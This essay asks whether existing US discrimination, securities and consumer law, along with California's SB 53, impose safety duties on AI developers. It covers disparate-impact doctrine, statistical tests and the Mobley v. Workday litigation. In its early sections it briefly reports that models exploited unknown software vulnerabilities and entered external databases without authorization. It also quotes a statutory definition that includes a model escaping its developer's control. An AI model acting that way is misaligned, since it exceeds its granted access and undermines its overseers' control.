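# Whether existing anti-discrimination and disclosure law can impose safety duties on AI developers

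## What a safety duty is and which laws are in question

No federal statute in the United States requires an AI company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. Many other laws do apply to AI companies. Employers may not discriminate in hiring, whether or not they use software to do it. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks they face. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage severe risks. Legislatures wrote most of these laws for other purposes, many of them decades before large language models existed, but some have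 led companies to test, monitor or document their AI systems. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree on whether such laws can do the same for the gravest risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

### One model, two uses

Suppose a developer, meaning a company that builds or substantially modifies an AI model, sells access to a general-purpose language model. An employer uses the model to read job applications and rank the applicants. Another user, with the same kind of account, asks the same model for help making a pathogen more contagious.

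The employer is a deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people, or that offers the system to them. If the rankings put women at a disadvantage, there are identifiable rejected applicants, and the employer is an intermediary between them and the developer. By contrast, the person typing the pathogen request is not a deployer, at least under the definitions in the EU's AI Act, which, as *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out, exclude private use. If the request comes through the developer's own chat service, the developer is also the deployer. Until someone releases the pathogen, there are no victims and no way to tell who they would be.

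Legislators have tended to treat discrimination by automated systems and the risks of frontier models as two subjects. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, separated relatively simple prediction tools that can automate discrimination from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2025 the committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote". By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described formerly hypothetical risks as documented, citing models that had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered external databases without authorization. The split by type of technology is also dated. When an employer can screen applicants with a general-purpose model, one product raises both problems,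 and the differences lie in how it is used and which law applies to that use.

### Duties and incentives

A safety duty is a legal obligation to take steps to reduce the harm an AI system may cause. Arguments about AI and existing law often confuse this duty with an obligation to report on the harm or a financial reason to avoid it, both of which are weaker.

A safety duty is a kind of conduct duty, an obligation to act or refrain from acting in a certain way. New York City, for example, bars employers from using AI tools in hiring unless they carry out a bias audit every year. An employer that skips the audit breaks the law even if its tool is fair. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) cites this rule as a model to avoid.

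A disclosure duty is an obligation to give investors, regulators, customers or the public true and sufficiently complete information. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that writes in its annual report, truthfully and in full, that terrorists might misuse its model has met this duty even if it then changes nothing about the model.

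A law creates an incentive when it makes a company liable for harm but lets the company choose its precautions. Most state statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices work this way. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) calls them "typically reactive": they require no audits or impact assessments, and enforcement may not come until someone has been harmed. Under such a statute, a developer that does no safety testing may never be held liable if no harm results. The incentive can still be strong. A company that sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 million judgment has reason to spend up to $100,000 to remove that chance. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the incentive stops growing at about the point where the harm becomes catastrophic.

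Anti-discrimination law is harder to classify. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. The prohibition imposes a conduct duty to avoid unlawful discrimination, but it does not separately require employers to test their practices. Employers test because they cannot otherwise know whether they comply. How close this pressure comes to an obligation depends on what an employer must prove when someone challenges a practice.

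Calling a law a duty does not settle how much it matters in practice. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Private parties can enforce AB 2013 through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Publishing the information may invite copyright or privacy claims worth far more, so a developer may rationally decide to breach the duty and stay silent. Still, an enforcer can act on a breach of duty before anyone is hurt, which a bare incentive does not allow. This matters for a danger such as a pathogen, where acting only after the harm would be too late.

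### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Legislatures enact statutes, and agencies write regulations under powers that statutes give them. Valid regulations bind companies too. For example, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the rule behind risk disclosure to investors, is an SEC regulation. Agencies also issue guidance explaining how they read the law, and presidents issue executive orders instructing agencies. Both rank below statutes and regulations, and neither can amend a statute. This limit mattered in 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. As Brennen and colleagues note, the order changed neither the statutes nor the Supreme Court's reading of them. It could, however, change how willing federal agencies were to bring cases.

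Three kinds of enforcer bring most cases. An injured person can sue where the law provides a private right of action, as a rejected applicant can under Title VII. A public agency can act within its field, as the SEC can against a misleading filing or the Federal Trade Commission against false claims for an AI product. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces state law on the public's behalf, and some statutes leave enforcement to that officer alone. Under Illinois's new frontier AI law, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and nobody else gains a right to sue. An applicant whom the model ranked unfairly can therefore go to court even if the government takes no interest, while enforcement over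 the pathogen request depends largely on whether officials choose to act.

### Which law counts as existing

Existing law here means law in force in December 2026. That includes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose effective date was January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The date excludes New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's AI law, which both take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported, but its most demanding parts, a published risk framework and a yearly independent audit, begin only in 2028. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take care against algorithmic discrimination, but the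 state has since repealed it in favor of a lighter disclosure rule due to take effect in 2027, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026). Commentary from 2025 that treats Colorado as the leading American example of a conduct duty for AI is therefore out of date.

The remaining laws fall into two groups, and the answer to the main question differs between them. The general laws, which predate modern AI, are Title VII, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the securities laws, and federal and state rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. They have long been enforced, but legislators wrote them to govern employers, landlords, lenders and sellers of shares, and to address injuries to particular people or to investors.

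The recent AI-specific transparency statutes, of which SB 53 is the main one in force, apply expressly to developers and specify the danger they address. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on a certain scale. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the definitions in all three states are nearly identical and cover a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident may involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or other serious crime without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control. This definition is wider than catastrophic misuse, which is deliberate use by someone other than the developer to cause mass death or very large damage. SB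 53's requirements are modest, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of the bill, called the approach "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety.

The claim that existing law already covers bioweapons risk may thus be true of SB 53 but not of the Civil Rights Act. SB 53 is also more vulnerable to challenge. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

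The EU has gone further toward conduct duties. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to assess and mitigate risks before they put a product on the market. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act's obligations on deployers address misuse "only indirectly", mainly by requiring them to use the system according to its instructions.

### The argument, premise by premise

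The case for finding a duty against catastrophic misuse in law that already exists has three premises:

1. These laws bind AI developers.
2. Complying with them requires safety measures.
3. Those measures, or the same legal reasoning, extend to catastrophic misuse.

It is not obvious that these laws bind developers at all. Title VII regulates employers, and in the example the employer did the hiring while the developer only sold access to a model. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes a case in which a federal court allowed a claim to proceed against a vendor of hiring software on the theory that the vendor acted as its customers' agent. That theory is easier to apply to a company whose product exists to screen applicants than to one that sells a general-purpose model. The SEC's risk-disclosure rules apply only to companies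 that have registered with it.

A law can give developers an incentive to take safety measures without imposing a duty to take them, which is a problem for the claim that compliance requires such measures. A company can satisfy securities law with a truthful annual report even if its model is unsafe. Similarly, a fair hiring tool satisfies Title VII even if no one tested it, although no sensible employer would count on an untested tool being fair.

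Extending any of this to catastrophic misuse is the hardest step, and there are two ways to attempt it. One is to reuse the measures themselves. An audit that compares how often a model recommends men and women does not show whether the model will explain how to alter a virus, so the tests do not carry over. Staff who can delay a release, logs of how customers use the model, and contract terms that forbid certain uses might. The other way is to extend the legal reasoning. If the law can hold an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps it could hold a developer liable for refusing a safer design. But discrimination law depends on comparing how a practice treats one group with how it treats another, and no such comparison is possible for a pandemic that has not happened.

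Combining premises from different statutes does not establish a safety duty. Securities law binds the developer, discrimination law leads to testing, and SB 53 mentions weapons, but a developer's obligation to inform investors does not become an obligation to test just because discrimination law gives employers a reason to test.

### Enough law, or gaps

Those who think existing law largely suffices mostly start from the harm. Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that a candidate rejected because of race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor or a badly designed algorithm, and that special rules for AI deter its use and favor large firms. The Cato Institute likewise prefers generally applicable laws to ones aimed at AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) would apply existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety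 while evidence accumulates, since a premature mandate may be hard to undo. ACT | The App Association's *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, an industry group's survey, finds enforceable obligations for developers as well as deployers across civil rights, consumer protection and product liability. Some enforcers agree. Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 memorandum in which Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, set out how the state's civil rights, privacy, consumer and antitrust laws already apply. People who want much less AI development have also turned to existing law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November 2026 with three other nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX,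 rests on California's general statute against unfair business practices. Apart from that lawsuit, nearly all the examples in this camp involve somebody who has already lost a job, a loan or some money, so they are good evidence about the hiring use of the model but offer little about the pathogen.

Those who see gaps in existing law find them in different places. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* finds trouble inside discrimination law itself, because an AI system has no discernible intent and an employer can often defend a predictive tool as a business necessity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it unclear whether liability law suits general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and many companies share responsibility for one system. Brennen and colleagues find a good deal of protection for consumers but put chemical, biological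 and nuclear weapons outside the scope of consumer protection altogether. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Their explanation is that no single person can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone. The same problem applies to the risk from a pathogen that has not been released. New transparency statutes have support even at AEI, the institute that published Lyons. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, would add only narrow safeguards, such as robust documentation, and anchor them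 in established legal regimes. On that view, developers would still be governed mainly by existing law, and the new rules would supply the records needed to enforce it.

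## Disparate impact and the testing it demands

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not expressly mention disparate impact. The Supreme Court read liability for it into Title VII in 1971, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

### Liability without intent

The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to its labor department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. On that date, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates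 and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute this. The company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. It lost because it had never studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to job performance, and because white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas. The Court held that any test must assess a candidate's fitness for the particular job, rather than general ability "in the abstract".

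The main test in *Griggs* was a general intelligence test that its makers had not designed for work in a power station. A general-purpose language model that ranks job applications is in much the same position. The Court also relied on guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Under those guidelines, a test maker's claim to expertise did not by itself justify using the test. By the same logic, an employer could not defend its rankings merely by citing the reputation of the model's developer.

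In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate impact cases harder to win by moving much of the burden of proof from employers to workers. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), and shifted the burden of justifying employment practices back to employers.

### The three steps

Under Title VII, the person complaining must first show that "a particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this showing the prima facie case. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter for a language model, since even its developer may be unable to say which parts of a résumé produced a ranking.

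The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by the EEOC and three other federal agencies, describes the evidence those agencies would accept, known as validation. An employer can show that scores predict performance on the job, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. To show that a model's rankings of applicants predict performance, an employer might compare the ranks of the people it hired with their later performance reviews. Under the guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking people if ranking has the greater adverse impact.

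Some scholars think AI tools will pass this step too easily. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* relays an argument by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz about proxies, which are facts such as a postcode that stand in for race or sex. If developers built a tool to predict a legitimate business outcome, any proxy it relies on helps with that prediction, so the employer can call the proxy necessary. The argument is strongest for a tool trained on data about who succeeded in the job. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that an employer has asked to rank résumés, because nobody optimized the model to predict job success and the employer would have to find evidence that its rankings do so.

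If the employer justifies the practice, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative must serve the employer's needs with a smaller disparate impact.

### Measuring a disparity

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the model advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The women's selection rate is 20% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of about 0.67. Federal agencies would generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, because the ratio is below the 0.80 threshold set by the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines.

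The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does, by asking how often a gap this large would arise by chance if the model treated both groups alike. A common version divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, in this case 25%. The standard error is about 0.0194, so z is 0.10/0.0194, or about 5.2. Chance alone produces a z larger than 1.96, in either direction, about 5% of the time, and 5% is a conventional cutoff. A value of 5.2 is far beyond it, so here the two measures agree. With other numbers they do not:

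| Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,800 of 10,000 | 0.93 | 3.1 | No | Yes |

The two smallest pools come from Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They point out that if the firm with twenty applicants had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have shown adverse impact against men. The gap is stronger evidence of a real disparity at the firm with 200 applicants, but it is still not statistically significant at the 5% level.

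The same conflict occurs in real cases. In 2003, 25 white and 8 Black firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took an exam for promotion to captain. Of these, 16 white and 3 Black candidates passed. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.59, well under four-fifths. Yet Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 24% that chance alone would produce a result at least this unusual.

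Raghavan and Kim say the four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though developers sometimes treat it as one. The agencies that wrote it called it a rule of thumb, and under their guidelines a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. Courts have found disparate impact where selection rates satisfied the rule and declined to find it where they didn't. They rely more on tests of statistical significance, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Boston refused to make that a requirement, in a case about a police drug test that nearly everyone passed. The disagreement matters for AI because software can screen very many people. With 20,000 applicants, a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant even though it easily passes the four-fifths rule.

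### Why employers test, and why the law does not make them

An employer that waits for a lawsuit before examining a tool's results will have to defend a tool it has already used on thousands of people. Testing beforehand lets the employer find a disparity while it can still change the tool, and collect the evidence of job relevance it would need in court.

The possibility of a less discriminatory alternative gives employers another reason to compare several versions of a tool. Two sets of instructions for the model might predict job performance equally well but have female-to-male selection ratios of 0.67 and 0.90. An employer using the first set is exposed to liability if a plaintiff finds the second and the employer refuses to switch. New Haven paid a consultant $100,000 to develop and administer its firefighter exams, so trying out several versions would have been expensive. Rewriting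 a model's instructions and running old applications through it again is cheap for both the employer and the plaintiff's expert. Under the guidelines, which go further than the statute here, an employer that has to validate a tool should also investigate suitable alternatives with as little adverse impact as possible.

Tests before release can also reveal what no one can reconstruct later. Raghavan and Kim argue that whoever builds or audits a model has information that a court looking back at hiring decisions will lack, and can apply better measures than comparing selection rates. They also warn that a developer who aims for equal selection rates can game the measure. And a developer cannot determine the disparity for every customer, because it depends partly on who applies.

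These reasons do not amount to a duty, because Title VII makes an employer liable only for an unjustified impact or for refusing an alternative. An employer could also argue from the word "refuses" that it must know of an alternative before it can be liable for rejecting it. The guidelines do not require an employer to validate a selection process that has no adverse impact.

The federal scheme comes closest to a testing duty in its record-keeping provisions. The guidelines say employers should keep records showing the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept them, and employs fewer members of a group than the labor market would suggest, federal agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact. An employer that deliberately avoids keeping these records therefore takes a legal risk, at least when the agencies are willing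 to draw the inference.

### The risks of testing and of correcting

Testing also creates evidence that a plaintiff may obtain during litigation. A spreadsheet showing that a model advances women at two-thirds the rate of men provides most of a prima facie case. If it also shows that engineers found a fairer version and managers rejected it, the plaintiff has much of what the third step requires. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to run a test unless it is prepared to act on the result.

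Acting on the result can be unlawful too. Title VII prohibits both intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) and disparate impact, and New Haven was caught between the two in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The captain exam was one of two promotion exams that 118 firefighters took in 2003. On both exams, Black and Hispanic candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates or a little more. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters whose scores would likely have earned them promotions then sued for intentional discrimination.

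The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that before an employer takes a race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A statistical disparity alone does not meet that standard, since liability also depends on whether the test was job related and whether the employer refused an equally valid alternative. The city had no good evidence against the exams on either point. The consultant had interviewed officers, ridden along with crews and built the questions around the job, and the city had never requested the technical report its contract with the consultant provided for.

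Under the decision, a company that tests only for disparity produces evidence against itself without gaining the right to make a race-based correction. If the company also tests whether the tool predicts performance and whether an alternative would work as well, it learns either how to defend the tool or why the tool must change.

Whether an employer may change a test depends on timing as much as evidence. The Court left employers free to consider, before they administer a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. But New Haven could not discard the results once candidates had relied on them. A separate provision of Title VII bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. An engineer who lowers the model's cutoff for women after seeing the rankings would therefore violate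 the statute. Before anyone has applied, the same engineer could probably remove a factor that disadvantages women and is unrelated to the job.

The law is less settled for methods in between, such as using data on race during training to shrink a gap. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that *Ricci* left doubts about whether disparate-impact rules are constitutional, doubts that grew after the Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. A developer trying to make a model fairer therefore has a strong reason to act early and to choose a fix that does not depend on an individual's group.

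### Housing, credit and age

The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but required plaintiffs to connect the disparity to a specific policy of the defendant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no provision like section 2000e-2(k), so lenders' exposure has depended largely on Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, and on the rule's official commentary.

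Age discrimination law gives employers less reason to search for alternatives, because they can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, without showing that no fairer practice was available. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age. Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age. The question has come up in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a vendor of hiring software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Workday argued that an earlier ruling in favor of applicants depended on deference to the EEOC, which courts no longer owe, and that the district court replied that the ruling did not depend on that deference.

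### The federal retreat

Since January 2025 the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for disparate-impact claims. The first step, according to Chang, came on January 27, when the EEOC took down guidance from its website on how Title VII's adverse-impact rules apply to algorithmic hiring tools. In April, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and expressly included Title VII. On December 10, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money.

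The retreat continued in 2026. The president had removed two Democratic commissioners from the EEOC, which left it without a quorum for much of 2025. The appointment of a second Republican restored the quorum, as Today's General Counsel reported in *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins found the repeal of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, on the commission's regulatory agenda that summer, but noted that an agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law. By October, the proposal had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Later that month, the commission revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

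None of these actions changed section 2000e-2(k), and only Congress can rewrite the three steps or the employer's burden of proving business necessity. Weaker federal enforcement still matters because few applicants can see the selection rates of the employer that rejected them. The Supreme Court could also strike down the provision. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately in *Ricci* that the Court had only postponed deciding whether disparate-impact liability is consistent with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

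Repealing the 1978 guidelines would free employers from some paperwork, but it would also remove the agencies' assurance that a process with no adverse impact needs no validation. Courts would keep using significance tests, which never depended on the guidelines.

Disparate-impact doctrine in credit is more exposed to a change of administration because so much of it is set out in a regulation. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed to remove the effects test and to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Such an amendment would remove far more than the loss of EEOC guidance does, although courts would still ultimately decide what the Act means. The Federal Trade Commission has also retreated from disparate impact, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

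### State rules now in force

Three states have moved in the opposite direction. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment, in a law separate from its frontier AI statute. The amendment's effective date is January 1, 2026, according to Herbosch. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. They must also give notice that they are using AI for these purposes, but the law does not require them to test it.

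New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under the state's general anti-discrimination statute. The rules cover automated tools and apply to housing, lending and employment. A lender or employer in New Jersey therefore faces disparate-impact claims under state law whatever happens to Regulation B or the 1978 guidelines.

California comes closest to rewarding tests directly. Its Civil Rights Council issued regulations on automated decision systems in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. Employers must keep relevant records, including data from these systems, for four years. When someone brings a discrimination claim, the court or agency may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. A lack of testing can also count as evidence. Employers can still choose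 not to test, but they can no longer assume that having no results is safer.

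## When the developer answers for discrimination by its customers' systems

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination at work cover much the same organizations, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors. None of them mentions software makers. A rejected applicant who wants to sue the developer of a hiring tool must therefore show that the developer belongs in one of these categories, or find a law that prohibits the act no matter who commits it.

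### One applicant against one vendor

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes human-resources software, but none of the employers he had applied to through it. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through Workday and been rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour.

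Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024. The court found that it did not support any theory under which the statutes would cover Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). Mobley rewrote the complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his main claims go ahead (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2024). She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they could add up to a violation.

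Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, a business that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the openings himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied. Lin did not rule on Mobley's argument that Workday was an "indirect employer", a company that interferes with someone's chances of working for somebody else. Mobley succeeded with the argument that Workday acted as its customers' agent.

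In law, an agent acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. All three federal employment statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this wording only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin held that Workday had raised the argument too late and that it was wrong anyway, because the text prohibits agents themselves from discriminating. Since the 1980s, federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that an agent is directly liable when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. In one case, an outside company administering retirement benefits was liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are also traditional functions, and that the statutes don't distinguish between functions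 performed by a person and those performed by a program.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to suppose that a vendor knowingly supplied a tool that screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it did not know. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability nobody would be liable for it. The employers would still face a disparate-impact claim, though. Mobley's case also ended up resting on disparate impact, because Lin found no facts in his complaint to suggest that Workday meant to discriminate.

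Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, a law firm's summary, describes the ruling as the first on whether developers of algorithmic hiring tools can be independently liable for discrimination. Lin wrote that if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, neither the maker of the spreadsheet software nor the email provider that carries the rejections is the employer's agent. Workday was different because its tools allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than only carrying out the employer's criteria.

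Which side of that line Workday's product falls on is a question of fact. Lin inferred from the middle-of-the-night rejections that software had made the decision. An article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), suggests that the employer may instead have set a minimum qualification that Mobley did not meet, which the software simply applied. If so, Workday would be in the same position as the spreadsheet maker.

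### How the case has grown

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people in a similar position can opt in to a single lawsuit. The certification is preliminary, and its only direct effect was to have notice sent to potential members. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the collective as people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the result must have either reached the employer or been an automatic rejection.

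Workday replied that the collective had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. A low score could count as a denied recommendation even if the software cannot reject an applicant by itself. Developers therefore cannot avoid the agent theory just by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. Lin also defined the injury broadly, as having to compete on unequal footing. Applicants seeking a court order against the practice need not show that they would otherwise have got the job, though they may have to show more to collect damages.

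Chang describes the collective as covering about 1.1 billion applications. That number is Workday's count of all applications rejected through its platform during the period, including those its AI never scored. One person can account for hundreds of them. By November 2026, a little over 15,000 people had joined.

The collective also includes applicants whom employers screened with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024 that gives recruiters recommendations to review. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology. Lin rejected that objection in July 2025 and left only one argument for a later stage, that HiredScore's features use materially different scoring algorithms. A developer that buys another company's screening tool may therefore have to defend that tool in a lawsuit already under way.

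On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026), although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot. Workday asked to appeal that question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Lin refused in July because an appeal at that point would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has therefore not reviewed either the age ruling or the agent theory.

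The second ruling, on June 22, concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes agents directly liable for their own part in activities the act regulates. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also accepted that the act could apply to applicants living in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Several of the largest AI developers are also based in California, so this part of the ruling could matter to them even if the federal claims against Workday fail.

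The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed that request on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the plaintiffs' own experiences are poor evidence that the AI caused their rejections. But most applications fail with or without AI, and showing a disparate impact requires comparing how often older and younger applicants advance. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not make that comparison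 because the data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages.

Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has ruled on the merits, including whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage or whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

### Whether the agent theory needs the EEOC

The EEOC filed a brief in April 2024 supporting Mobley's view that the federal statutes could cover Workday. Two months later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidance on hiring algorithms. An obvious defense for Workday is to argue that courts should now reject the agent theory too.

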